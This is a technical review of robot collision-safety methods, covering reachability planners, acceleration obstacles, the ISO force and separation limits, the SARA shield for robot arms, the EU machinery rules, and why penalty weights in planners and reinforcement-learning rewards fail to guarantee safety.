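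Braking fully is a sensible choice for a ground robot. A value function is more general, because even in an unsafe state it gives a best command, the one that makes the worst outcome least bad. Many planners instead soften the condition by allowing violations but adding a large penalty for them, so that the computer always finds some command. For example, the drone controller by Schaefer and colleagues does this if its perception fails, and also moves the drone away from the person. A softened condition no longer guarantees anything, so it matters how often a robot has to use it.

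### Searching for a path with precomputed tables

Hu, Siu and Chen (2026), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Search Framework*, use value functions inside a path planner for a wheeled robot. Before the robot sets off, a desktop computer calculates three tables:

- the shortest time to the goal from each state, ignoring obstacles
- the states from which the robot cannot avoid the walls and furniture
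- the values of the game between the robot and a person who walks at 0.8 m/s in any direction

The first two tables took almost half an hour each and fill 1.4 and 1.2 gigabytes. The table for people took about five minutes and fills 24 megabytes.

While driving, the robot searches through sequences of short manoeuvres, using the first table to guide it towards the goal. It discards any manoeuvre that leads to an unsafe state. For people, it also applies a version of the barrier condition, comparing the game's value before and after each manoeuvre. The value may fall by at most 40 to 60% in half a second, depending on how close the person is and whether the robot is heading towards them.

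In simulation, the planner using the first two tables solved 97 of 100 random tasks among fixed obstacles. A planner that used straight-line distance and checked only for actual overlap with obstacles solved 81. Adding only one table raised this to 83 or 85, so most of the gain came from combining them.

The barrier condition mattered most when a simulated person walked straight at the robot without reacting to it. The planner with the condition succeeded in all five runs and began its detour about 3.5 m away. A version that discarded only states with a negative value failed in all five. In theory, a robot with an exact table and continuous control could wait until the value reached zero and still escape for the duration of the game. The limited duration and the search's half-second steps probably caused the failures.

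Hu and colleagues then had a real robot patrol a 9.6 by 5.4 m room with one or two people, who gave way to it only when it was stationary. The table shows the time for three rounds and the number of collisions.

| What the planner discards | Time, one person | Time, two people | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states and those where the value falls too fast | 158 s | 264 s | 0 |
| Unsafe states only | 118 s | 171 s | 0 |
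| Overlap with the person's present position | 112 s | 135 s | 4 |

Looking ahead clearly helped. The extra barrier condition made the robot 33% slower with one person and 54% slower with two, but there were no collisions left for it to prevent. Three rounds are too few to show whether the condition would be worth the slowdown over a longer period. The assumed walking speed is only half that of the person in the corridor. For someone walking at 1.6 m/s, the computer would have to recalculate the table for people, and the robot would probably stop more often.

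### Ruling out accelerations that lead to a collision

*Geometric Acceleration Obstacles* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses neither tables nor barrier functions. For each person, it finds every constant robot acceleration that would eventually lead to a collision if the person's acceleration also stayed constant. These accelerations form an "acceleration obstacle" that the robot has to avoid.

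Suppose the corridor robot can also accelerate sideways, and a person 3 m away is walking straight towards it at a constant 1.6 m/s. Robot and person are modelled as discs whose radii add up to 0.6 m. If the robot brakes at 1 m/s² and then reverses, they collide, because the gap would have to shrink by 3.38 m before the robot matched the person's speed. If it accelerates sideways at about 0.7 m/s², it gets past the person.

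The curved boundary of an acceleration obstacle is awkward to use in a fast calculation. Gao and colleagues replace it with a straight line that has all colliding accelerations on one side. They prove that, if accelerations stay constant, an acceleration on the other side never leads to a collision with this person. If the robot is heading for a collision, the line touches the curved boundary, and a setting determines whether the robot tends to brake or to swerve. If the robot would miss the person anyway, the line is derived from the directions in which it could just graze them. As with a barrier function, a quadratic program then finds the permitted acceleration closest to the planned one.

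In their simulations, a robot crossed a 25 m square among moving obstacles that did not react to it. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal without a collision in 100 runs for each number of obstacles, and the average computing time per command with 30 obstacles.

| Method | 10 obstacles | 20 obstacles | 30 obstacles | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric acceleration obstacles | 99% | 98% | 96% | 4.2 ms |
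| SICNav, which predicts how people will react | 99% | 96% | 92% | 42.0 ms |
| Predictive planner with a control barrier function | 100% | 95% | 85% | 22.6 ms |
| Dynamic window algorithm | 96% | 89% | 82% | 7.1 ms |
| ORCA, which expects others to share the avoiding | 97% | 86% | 67% | 3.4 ms |

The new method did best in the densest crowd, although its lead over SICNav could be due to chance. SICNav and ORCA were also at a disadvantage because these obstacles never reacted to the robot.

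The method still failed in four of the 100 densest runs, and its proof does not rule out such failures. With many people nearby, the lines can rule out every acceleration the motors can deliver, and the controller then penalizes crossing the lines instead of forbidding it. The proof does not guarantee that a robot with a permitted acceleration now will still have one at the next decision. The barrier function for the corridor does guarantee this, because full braking is always available.

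The other limitation is that Gao and colleagues assume in each calculation that everyone's acceleration stays constant, although they update their estimates 30 times a second. The Hamilton–Jacobi game instead allows for any movement within a person's limits. In a test with six pedestrians, a real robot drove at about 0.5 m/s without stopping or touching anyone, but it came within 12 cm of a pedestrian. Its maximum acceleration was 1.5 m/s², so it would have needed a third of a second to stop. Someone who turned towards it at 1.6 m/s would cover 53 cm in that time, so the robot did not have passive safety at that moment and depended on the pedestrian to keep walking as predicted.

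## Robot arms: separation distances and limits on contact

A robot arm that passes parts to someone across a workbench has to work within reach of their hands, and it will eventually touch them. Engineers can make the arm slow down as people approach and stop before anyone touches it, or they can let it keep moving, but gently enough that contact does no harm.

The first method is called speed and separation monitoring, and the second is called power and force limiting. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set rules for both in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, reports that these rules are now part of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot applications, which ISO (2025) published in a new edition in February 2025.

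The new edition also applies the term "collaborative" only to complete applications, not to robots themselves. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli explain in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) that this changed because people had come to believe that some arms were safe by design. Even a light, rounded arm is dangerous if it is holding a knife.

### A distance that depends on speed

Under speed and separation monitoring, the distance between person and robot must stay above

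S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z₁ + Z₂

| Term | What it allows for | Corridor robot at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Sₕ | The person's movement while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.68 m |
| Sᵣ | The robot's movement before it starts to brake | 0.05 m |
| Sₛ | The robot's movement while it brakes | 0.50 m |
| C | How far someone can reach in before the sensor detects them | depends on the sensor |
| Z₁ | Error in the person's measured position | depends on the sensor |
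| Z₂ | Error in the robot's own position | depends on the robot |

If the robot does not measure how fast the person is moving, the designer has to assume that the person is walking straight towards it at 1.6 m/s. The corridor robot reacts within 0.05 s and brakes for 1 s, so the person covers 1.6 × 1.05 = 1.68 m before the robot stops.

The first three terms add up to 2.23 m. In the symbols of the stopping proof, their sum is

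V(ε + v/b) + vε + v²/2b

which is exactly the passive-safety distance for a robot that holds its speed (a = 0). For a robot that might still be accelerating, the total becomes the 2.36 m of the basic theorem. The theorem therefore supports the standard's formula too, at least for a robot that moves as the model describes. The last three terms come on top. If a light barrier has beams so far apart that an arm fits between them, for example, C has to cover roughly the length of an arm.

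Most robot arms stop much faster than the corridor robot. An arm that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.05 s and brakes evenly to a stop in 0.2 s needs a separation distance of 0.55 m before the allowances are added. That is still too far for a person and an arm to work from the same box of screws.

### A collision as two masses and a spring

Power and force limiting requires a limit on how hard a robot may hit someone. ISO/TS 15066 sets a maximum force and pressure for each body region. Zanella and colleagues trace these limits largely to a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults to find how hard they could press before it hurt. For impacts shorter than half a second, the limits are twice as high, except on the face and skull.

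Engineers convert a force limit into a speed limit by modeling the collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass is the robot's effective mass M, the share of the arm's mass involved in the impact, and the other is the effective mass m of the body part. The spring represents the tissue and has stiffness k.

When the robot arrives at speed v, the spring compresses until both masses are moving at the same speed. Because momentum stays the same, that speed is Mv/(M + m). At this moment the compression and the force are at their greatest, and the kinetic energy that has disappeared is in the tissue:

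E = ½ · Mm/(M + m) · v²

A spring under force F stores the energy F²/2k, so a force limit F gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F · √((M + m)/(kMm))

An arm with an effective mass of 4 kg moving at 1 m/s has 2 J of kinetic energy. If it hits a hand, whose mass the standard gives as 0.6 kg, only 0.26 J goes into deforming the hand, because the hand moves away. The standard's energy limit for a blunt impact on a hand is 0.49 J, which this arm reaches at 1.37 m/s.

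### Trapped hands

A hand lying on a table cannot move away, so in the model it has infinite mass and its tissue has to absorb all of the arm's energy. At 1 m/s that is 2 J, compared with 0.26 J for a hand that is free to move. To stay within 0.49 J, the arm may move at most 0.5 m/s.

Contact with a free hand is brief, but an arm that traps a hand may keep pressing until it retreats or someone switches it off. The limits for sustained force, which are lower than those for brief contact, therefore apply as well. They cover a stationary robot that has someone pinned against a wall, which passive safety does not.

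Sharp tools widen the difference between hitting a free hand and hitting a trapped one. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which critical skin injuries to a free hand occurred only at 5 to 20 times the impact speed that injured a trapped one.

The arm has to be slow enough before it touches anyone. Thumm and colleagues point out that stopping it as soon as it detects resistance limits the squeezing afterwards, but comes too late to limit the first peak of force.

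The simplest way to achieve this is to use the standard's reduced-speed mode, which treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe if the robot has only blunt surfaces. At that speed, a 4 kg arm has 0.125 J of kinetic energy, slightly more than the standard's limit of 0.11 J for the face, and a heavier arm has even more.

### The SARA shield

Thumm and colleagues combine both methods in SARA shield, a safety filter for robot arms. It checks motions proposed by any planner, including a learned one. On their test robot, it ran a check about every 6 milliseconds.

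The shield takes the next short piece of the planned motion, adds a braking manoeuvre along the same path, and accepts or rejects the two together. If it rejects them, the arm follows the last braking manoeuvre that the shield accepted. The arm starts at rest and each accepted piece comes with a braking manoeuvre, so the arm always has an accepted way to stop.

**Reachable sets.** For each moment until the stop, the shield computes the region that each link of the arm and each part of the person's body could occupy. It assumes that no body part moves faster than 1.6 m/s and allows for measurement errors and delays, using the method of Schepp and colleagues. If no link's region overlaps a body part's region, contact is impossible, so the motion is safe at any speed.

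**Type of contact.** Where regions do overlap, the shield checks whether the arm could trap the body part, either against a fixed object such as the table or between two of its own links. It can rule this out in several ways:

- the body part cannot reach the table in time
- the gap between arm and table is wider than the body part
- every point on the link is moving away from the table
- the arm's construction prevents those two links from pinching anyone

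One end of a turning link can come down while the other goes up, so checking only the link's closest point to the table would not be enough. If two hands might lie on top of each other, the shield treats them as a single, thicker body part. Whenever it cannot rule out trapping, it assumes that trapping will occur.

**Energy.** Finally, the shield compares the arm's kinetic energy with a limit for the body part, the shape of the robot's surface and the type of contact. The limits for a hand, in joules, are:

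| Shape | Trapped hand | Free hand |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Wedge | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| Edge | 0.02 | 0.375 |
| Sheet | 0.11 | 0.9 |

A wedge is allowed to hit a free hand with four times as much energy as a blunt surface because the limits have different sources. The blunt limits come from the standard, which aims to prevent pain, while the other limits come from experiments on skin damage. Those experiments used tissue from animals' dew claws in place of human skin.

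Suppose the 4 kg arm carries a tool with an edge and needs 0.2 s to stop, and a hand is 20 cm away. The hand could move 32 cm in that time, so contact is possible. If the tool is passing sideways 30 cm above the table, it cannot trap the hand, and the limit of 0.375 J allows a speed of 0.43 m/s. If the tool is moving down towards the table, the limit is 0.02 J, which allows only 0.1 m/s. The arm may move faster than these speeds as long as it can slow down to them before the hand could first reach the tool.

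### How much work the arm gets done

To compare methods, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks at a bench, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, for three minutes each. They then simulated an arm moving back and forth between two places on the same bench. The table shows how much of its path the arm completed, compared with an arm that had no safety system. "Provable" means that the method guarantees safety under Thumm and colleagues' assumptions.

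| Method | Blunt tool | Sharp tool | Provable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 7% | 7% | yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 39% | 39% | no |
| Stop at the last possible moment before contact | 59% | 59% | yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 65% | 65% | no |
| Limit speed by effective mass, assuming a person who stands still | 83% | 80% | no |
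| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapping | 82% | 82% | yes |
| SARA shield | 93% | 93% | yes |

Even with the best possible stopping rule, this arm lost about two fifths of its work, so allowing gentle contact makes a large difference. The benefit of classifying contacts is less clear. Classifying them makes sense for sharp tools, whose limits are much higher when the hand is free. For a blunt tool, the published limits are the same whether or not the hand is free, so they do not account for the gain from 82% to 93%.

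The people in the recordings worked beside a stationary robot, so they could not react to its movements. When the researchers ran two of the methods on a real arm with someone working beside it, the results were similar to those from the recordings: 94% for SARA shield and 56% for stopping at the last moment.

### Testing the force of contact

Thumm and colleagues also had the arm press a force sensor against a fixed surface, with four tool shapes and settings for five body parts. None of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. The researchers gave the shield the position of the "body part", so the test covered energy control but not the tracking of people. A separate force sensor on the arm triggered the release, because SARA shield limits only the initial impact.

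In the free-contact tests, the arm hit a pendulum, and the height of the swing was used to calculate the energy the pendulum received. The pendulums weighed 1.1 to 5.1 kg, and a 6.1 kg pendulum was also used at all but the highest setting. In 145 collisions, the pendulum never received more energy than the limit. A pendulum cannot gain more energy than the arm had, but it can gain much less, particularly if the collision is not springy, so these results do not show that the arm's own energy was below the limit.

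The shield allows for hands moving at 1.6 m/s when it works out whether contact is possible, but its energy limit assumes that the person does not add to the speed of the impact. Neither test examines this assumption closely enough. If the 4 kg arm with a blunt surface is moving at its limit of 0.5 m/s and a free hand comes towards it at 1.6 m/s, the two-mass model gives about 1.1 J in the hand, more than twice the energy limit. Many other methods make the same assumption, but passive safety does not need it.

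### Limits that are too strict and too lax

Zanella and colleagues question several steps in the standard's calculation, though some of their objections affect only its justification. For example, the standard derives its speed limits by assuming that the body absorbs all the energy lost in the collision and nothing bounces back, which is rarely true. But the tissue is under the greatest load before any rebound begins, so the limits are the same without this assumption.

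The standard estimates a robot's effective mass as the payload plus half the mass of the robot's moving parts. The real value depends on the arm's pose and the direction of the impact. In most poses the estimate is too high, which slows the arm unnecessarily, but in some it is too low, which permits an unsafe speed.

For trapped body parts, the standard lowers the permitted force but keeps the two-mass model, in which the hand can recoil. Zanella and colleagues conclude that this model may underestimate the danger. They recommend treating the body part as immovable and applying the limit for sustained force, which is half as high for a hand. This cuts the permitted energy stored in the tissue to a quarter, so the 4 kg arm would have to approach a trapped hand at no more than 0.25 m/s. SARA shield also treats the hand as immovable but allows 0.5 m/s for a blunt surface and relies on a quick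 release to limit squeezing.

The opposite mistake is to treat every contact as if it trapped the person. Zanella and colleagues criticise controllers that limit the robot's whole kinetic energy to what the tissue can absorb, even when the person is free to recoil. This criticism applies to SARA shield, which limits the arm to 0.5 m/s for blunt contact with a free hand, where the two-mass model would allow 1.37 m/s. However, the lower limit leaves a margin for the hand's own speed, up to about 0.9 m/s.

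To measure how much such simplifications slow a robot, Zanella and colleagues calculated speed limits for a Franka Emika Panda, a common research arm, across its workspace. The second column gives the average limit when the robot's effective mass and the body part it might hit are known and trapping is ruled out. The other columns show how much of this speed remains under simpler assumptions.

| Body part | Limit with full information | Standard's mass estimate | Trapping always possible | Both | Both, and any contact might be with the face |
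|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 2.21 m/s | 90% | 26% | 14% | 5% |
| Lower arms and wrists | 1.69 m/s | 78% | 37% | 20% | 6% |
| Chest | 1.55 m/s | 57% | 49% | 27% | 6% |
| Face | 0.22 m/s | 70% | 85% | 47% | 46% |

A robot that cannot distinguish a hand from a face has to move at no more than 0.1 m/s wherever it could hit someone. With full information, it could approach a hand about 20 times as fast. These limits apply to speed at the moment of impact. Output would fall by less than a factor of 20, because a robot also spends time gripping, waiting and moving where nobody can reach it.

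The limits for the hand also show how much room the standard leaves for interpretation. In the two-mass model, the limit that Zanella and colleagues use for a brief impact on a hand corresponds to about 1.1 J, while Thumm and colleagues take 0.49 J from the final draft of the 2025 edition.

Higher speed limits make the sensors more important. If a camera mistakes a face for a hand, the robot may approach it at ten times the speed a face can tolerate. A slow arm with no camera does not have this problem. Zanella and colleagues note that most factories still choose fixed limits, partly because perception is not reliable enough and partly because simple systems cost less.

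### Robots that walk or drive

ISO 10218-2 does not cover the corridor robot. It excludes the hazards of mobility when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform, as well as any place open to the public. The gap in coverage is wider for self-balancing robots, such as humanoids. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, the rules for driverless trucks exclude these machines, and ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, does not apply in industry.

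Humanoids also make it harder to guarantee a fail-safe stop. SARA shield relies on an arm staying still once it has stopped and its brakes are on. A two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright, so if someone cuts the power, it may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. In a report on humanoids, IEEE (2025), a professional association of engineers, found that most existing standards assume a robot is fixed in place or stable without active control.

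ISO is drafting two standards for industrial mobile robots. ISO 25785-1, for self-balancing robots, had reached the committee draft stage by June 2026, according to ISO. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier that belongs to the working group, gives a three-year timetable for it starting in July 2025, which would mean publication around mid-2028. ISO 26058-1, for other industrial mobile robots, was at the earlier working draft stage. Both standards apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so neither will cover a humanoid in a shop or a hospital lobby.

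### The EU Machinery Regulation

Standards are voluntary in principle, but machines sold in the European Union must also meet legal requirements. The EU Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, replacing a directive from 2006. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes the regulation as better suited than the directive to software, autonomous systems and artificial intelligence.

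A change to EU law that took effect in July 2026 moved the rules for high-risk AI in machines out of the AI Act. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that, until then, no binding AI-specific rules apply to a system such as a forklift's automatic emergency brake. EUROGIP notes that the general health and safety requirements still apply in full. Specific duties, such as those on the quality of training data, are missing in the meantime.

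In Northern Ireland, AI in a machine counts as high-risk only if two conditions both hold, according to the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). First, the AI must either serve a safety function or be able to endanger people if it fails. Second, the machine must belong to a category for which the regulation provides outside assessment. The UK government expects few current machines to meet both conditions.

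The first condition could matter for the design of robots with a safety filter. If a learned planner proposes motions and a conventional filter checks every one, a bad proposal should not endanger anybody, so the planner probably does not perform a safety function. A neural network that gives the filter the positions of people's hands clearly does perform one.

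## Why a penalty is not a constraint

Designers often add a safety penalty to the objective that a planner minimizes. In the earlier example of the robot that squeezed past a person, the penalty was too low. But even a penalty that uses the right safety formula can allow collisions that a constraint would rule out.

### A squared penalty allows a small violation

Suppose a planner picks the corridor robot's speed v while the nearest person is a distance d away. As a constraint, the task is to drive as fast as possible while D(v) ≤ d, where D is the passive-safety distance from the stopping proof. For the corridor robot,

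D(v) = v²/2 + 1.7v + 0.16

in metres, so at a distance of 2.36 m the answer is 1 m/s. With a squared penalty, the planner instead minimises

−v + w·max(0, D(v) − d)²

The first term rewards speed. The second is zero while the distance is sufficient and otherwise grows with the square of the shortfall. The designer chooses the weight w.

At the optimum, a little more speed gains exactly as much as it adds to the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

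D(v) − d = 1/(2w(v + 1.7))

where v + 1.7 is the rate at which D grows with speed. The right-hand side is positive for every finite w, so the optimum always violates the condition. For w = 10 and v near 1 m/s, the shortfall is 1/(20 × 2.7) m, or 1.9 cm.

The squared penalty is almost flat near the boundary, so small violations are barely penalised. Crossing it by one centimetre subtracts 10 × 0.01² = 0.001 points, but lets the robot drive 0.0037 m/s faster, which adds 0.0037 points.

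The last column of the table gives the robot's speed at contact if it accelerates for one more interval and then brakes fully while the person keeps walking towards it.

| Weight w | Chosen speed | Shortfall | Speed at contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.52 m/s | 1.55 m | 0.78 m/s |
| 1 | 1.07 m/s | 18 cm | 0.11 m/s |
| 10 | 1.01 m/s | 1.9 cm | 0.01 m/s |
| 100 | 1.00 m/s | 0.2 cm | 0.001 m/s |

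A robot creeping at 1 cm/s would hardly hurt anyone, and the designer could add 2 cm to the required distance. However, the shortfall also depends on the other terms in the objective. If someone makes speed ten times as important and leaves the safety term unchanged, with w at 10, the shortfall grows to 18 cm.

*Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the squared penalty as one step in a longer method, which solves a sequence of problems with increasingly heavy penalties so that their solutions approach the solution of the constrained problem. A planner with a fixed weight solves only one problem in that sequence. *Embedded nonlinear model predictive control for obstacle avoidance using PANOC* (2019) notes that such penalties are still common in robotics.

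### Exact penalties

Leaving out the square removes the flat part:

−v + w·max(0, D(v) − d)

Now every centimetre of shortfall adds the same amount to the penalty, including the first. Near 1 m/s, the robot gains 1/2.7 = 0.37 m/s of speed per metre of shortfall, so with any weight above 0.37 the optimum satisfies the condition exactly. Engineers call this an exact penalty. *A Parallel Vector-form LDL⊤ Decomposition for Accelerating Execution-time-certified ℓ1-penalty Soft-constrained MPC* (2024) gives the general rule that a finite weight is enough if it exceeds the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much the best result would improve if the constraint were slightly looser.

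The multiplier changes with the situation. With w = 0.4, the robot keeps to the limit when the person is 2.36 m away. But at any distance below 1.84 m, even 20 cm, the optimum is 0.8 m/s, although the condition allows only 0.44 m/s at 1 m. In this example, any weight above 0.59 works at every distance, and that threshold is easy to find because D has a simple formula.

*A recursively feasible and convergent Sequential Convex Programming procedure* (2018) states that designers choose large weights because they do not know the multipliers in advance in most problems, and that an optimiser may still settle on a solution that breaks the constraints. Exact penalties are also less convenient to compute. *Gauss-Newton Runge-Kutta Integration for Efficient Discretization of Optimal Control Problems* (2023) uses squared penalties because they fit directly into its fast least-squares method, whereas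 the exact form needs extra variables and inequalities.

### The price of a collision

An exact penalty works when the planner can calculate whether a plan breaks the condition. Many planners instead estimate the probability of a collision and minimise an objective that includes the expected penalty. Suppose a direct path carries a collision risk of 1 in 1,000, and a detour that avoids the risk takes 2 seconds longer. If the designer sets the penalty for a collision at C seconds of delay, the expected penalty on the direct path is C/1,000 seconds. The planner takes the detour only if C is above 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes.

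A higher penalty makes collisions less likely but does not rule them out. With a penalty of a million seconds, the planner still takes the direct path whenever the risk of collision is below 2 in a million. If 1,000 robots each take a 1-in-a-million risk 100 times a day, they will have one collision every ten days on average.

An infinite penalty does not help either. Nearly every path among people carries some risk, so nearly every path would get an infinite penalty, and the planner could not rank a path with a 1 in 10 risk below one with a 1 in a billion risk. The planner also multiplies the penalty by an estimated probability, so an estimate that is ten times too low has the same effect as cutting the penalty to a tenth.

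A penalty allows a small risk in exchange for a benefit. That can be reasonable, and people accept such risks whenever they drive, but it is not what a designer who intended "never" meant to specify. The passive-safety condition needs no penalty weight, because it does not depend on how likely a person is to make a given movement.

### When no plan satisfies a hard constraint

Model predictive control plans the robot's motion over the next few seconds, carries out the first part and then plans again. Its optimiser can treat the safe distance as a hard constraint, which every plan must meet.

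As with a safety filter, there may be no permitted command, for example if someone steps out of a doorway 1.5 m ahead of the corridor robot while it moves at 1 m/s. Engineers call such a problem infeasible.

The usual remedy is again to soften the constraint by heavily penalising the slack, the amount by which a plan misses the required distance. The paper on ℓ1 penalties reserves hard constraints for the motors' physical limits and treats limits on the state as soft, which makes keeping away from a person a soft constraint. This distinction is practical because an optimiser can always choose a command within the motors' range but cannot prevent someone from stepping forward.

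With an exact penalty and a large enough weight, softening the constraints changes nothing as long as a safe plan exists. When none exists, the optimiser searches for the least bad plan. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), which describes a planner for a robot that balances on a ball, counts how often the slack is above zero to show the designer how often the hard constraints could not be met. If the planner's solver fails to converge, the robot keeps its previous plan. That plan satisfied the constraints for an earlier prediction of the person's motion, but the person may have turned since.

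Infeasibility is a practical problem, particularly in crowds. *Chance-Constrained Sampling-Based MPC for Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2025) reports that solver failures in dense pedestrian traffic contributed to one controller exceeding its speed limits. *Proactive Local-Minima-Free Robot Navigation* (2026) limits forecasts to 4 seconds because longer ones can leave the solver without a solution or make the robot freeze.

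A fallback is more reliable if the designer proves it safe beforehand, as with full braking in the safety filters described earlier. The planner can then use soft penalties, as CoCoNav's does, while a separate check determines whether the robot may follow the plan.

### Collisions between two checks

Planners usually check a path only at separate moments, whether they use penalties or hard constraints. The paper on Gauss-Newton integration points out that the motion can violate a constraint between those moments.

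If the corridor robot and a person approach each other at a combined 2.6 m/s and the planner checks for collisions every 0.25 seconds, they move 0.65 m relative to each other between checks. The person may be 30 cm ahead of the robot's centre at one check and 35 cm behind it at the next. If the planner counts a collision only when their centres are within 25 cm, it adds no penalty, even though the planned path goes straight through the person. Increasing the penalty's weight would not help, because the penalty is zero at both checks.

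*Deploying SICNav in the Field* (2025) uses time steps of 0.25 seconds in a planner for a robot that drove among people. The planner replans ten times a second, which reduces the problem. Together, the checks from five successive plans are 0.05 seconds apart, so one of them would probably reveal the crossing, though the robot would then have less time to react.

A larger margin at each check guarantees the required clearance between checks. No moment is more than 0.125 seconds from a check, and the distance can change by at most 0.325 m in that time, so adding 0.325 m to the required clearance at every check is enough. With checks every 0.05 seconds, adding 6.5 cm is enough.

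### One bad event in a good average

A brief collision can barely change an average taken over time. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures collisions by averaging over all time steps in a run. If a robot makes a decision every 0.05 seconds, a one-minute run has 1,200 steps. Touching someone for 0.2 seconds takes up 4 of those steps, or 0.33%, which would pass a limit of 1%. In a ten-minute run, the same contact would be only 0.03%.

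Averages over people have the same weakness. Suppose a robot passes 999 people at 1.5 m and runs into one more. Its average closest distance is still 1.50 m, better than that of a robot that passes everyone at 1.4 m and hits nobody. Using the smallest distance instead of the average would reveal the collision. The next section covers numbers derived from logical formulas, which work this way.

### Constrained reinforcement learning

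In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, usually in simulation, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a separate score for unsafe behaviour and sets a limit on that score.

Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance*, trained a robot this way to follow one person through a simulated crowd of 39 others. The designer sets limits on how far the robot may intrude on people and obstacles, and a target for how closely it follows. At each step, the cost for people depends on the deepest intrusion on anyone, so one endangered person does not disappear among the rest. During training, the system adjusts the weight λ of each safety cost by the rule

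new λ = max(0, old λ + η(average cost − limit))

where η is a step size. The weight rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that deep learning should use constraints instead of penalties with fixed weights for non-negotiable requirements. A limit such as "at most 5 seconds near people" can be checked, and raising it visibly relaxes the requirement. Lowering a penalty's weight relaxes the requirement just as much but can pass for routine tuning. Finding a good weight can also take repeated training runs, as in an example about shrinking a neural network, where it took seven.

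Sometimes no weight works. Suppose a robot may spend at most 5 seconds within 1 m of people and has three options.

| Option | Delay | Time within 1 m of people |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 s | 0 s |
| Take a side passage | 6 s | 5 s |
| Drive straight through | 0 s | 10 s |

The side passage is the fastest option within the limit. If the robot minimises the delay plus w for each second near people, it prefers the side passage to waiting only when w is below 0.8, and to driving through only when w is above 1.2, so no weight makes it choose the side passage. Penalising only the seconds beyond the limit would work with any weight above 1.2, and Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt such penalties from their criticism.

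Constrained reinforcement learning usually limits only an average over many runs. In the example, the robot could wait in half its runs and drive straight through in the other half. It would then average 5 seconds near people and 5 seconds of delay. This meets the limit on average and is faster than taking the side passage, but half the runs exceed the limit.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists a limit on expected cost among the most popular constraints. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the expected cost stays within the limit throughout training with high probability, but states that this does not guarantee a low cost in every run. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) points out that the expected cost is also an average over starting situations, so a robot may meet the limit and still be unsafe in some of them.

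*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) adjusts the penalty's weight according to the average cost of the worst 5% of runs. If one run in 1,000 has a cost of 100 and the others have none, the overall average is 0.1, but the average of the worst 50 is 2. This makes rare collisions count for more but does not exclude them. In simulations with unfamiliar crowd behaviour, the complete method, which also models prediction errors more precisely, had a collision rate 5 to 7 percentage points lower than earlier methods.

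### Rewards that accepted crashes

It is easy to calculate how much risk a reward permits, but designers have not always done so. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten in detail. It proposed eight checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four reveals a flaw, while failing any of the others is a warning.

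| Check | Example |
|---|---|
| Does the reward prescribe a way of driving instead of measuring results? | Points for staying in the middle of the lane |
| Does it rank outcomes as people would? | A crash scores higher than staying parked |
| Does it accept too much risk? | Driving pays even with frequent crashes |
| Does it contain a loophole? | A car circles to collect points for progress |
| Is an outcome missing? | Passenger comfort |
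| Does an outcome count twice? | Separate penalties for collisions and repairs |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All eight teams that described their process had |
| Is the published description incomplete? | Only one of the ten papers was thorough |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. The crashing car scored higher under seven of the nine rewards for which they could calculate both scores. One reward gave 60 points for every 0.1 seconds of driving at 60 km/h and deducted 100 for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian, so less than 0.2 seconds of driving at that speed would offset the penalty.

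The other two rewards scored parking above a certain crash, but still scored driving above parking when the risk of a crash was high. One gave 0.8 points for a successful turn at a junction, −1 for staying parked and −10.1 for crashing. Driving therefore scores better than parking if at least 83% of attempts succeed, which on that 20 m route means one collision every 0.11 km. Under the stricter reward, the threshold was one every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 in the United States crashes a two-thousandth as often as that.

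These figures show what the rewards permit, not how the trained cars drove. A successful trip scored higher than a crash under all nine rewards, so there was still an incentive to avoid crashing. The comparison with human drivers is also rough, because the human figures cover only police-reported collisions and one of the seven rewards that favoured the crash came from a racing game.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million. If an hour of delay costs $20, preventing one death is worth about 2 billion seconds of delay, and a planner would take the 2-second detour whenever it avoided a risk of death above 1 in a billion.

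Simply raising the penalty can make learning fail. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that cars trained with only a collision penalty learned to stay almost still. Knox and colleagues propose starting with a light penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car improves.

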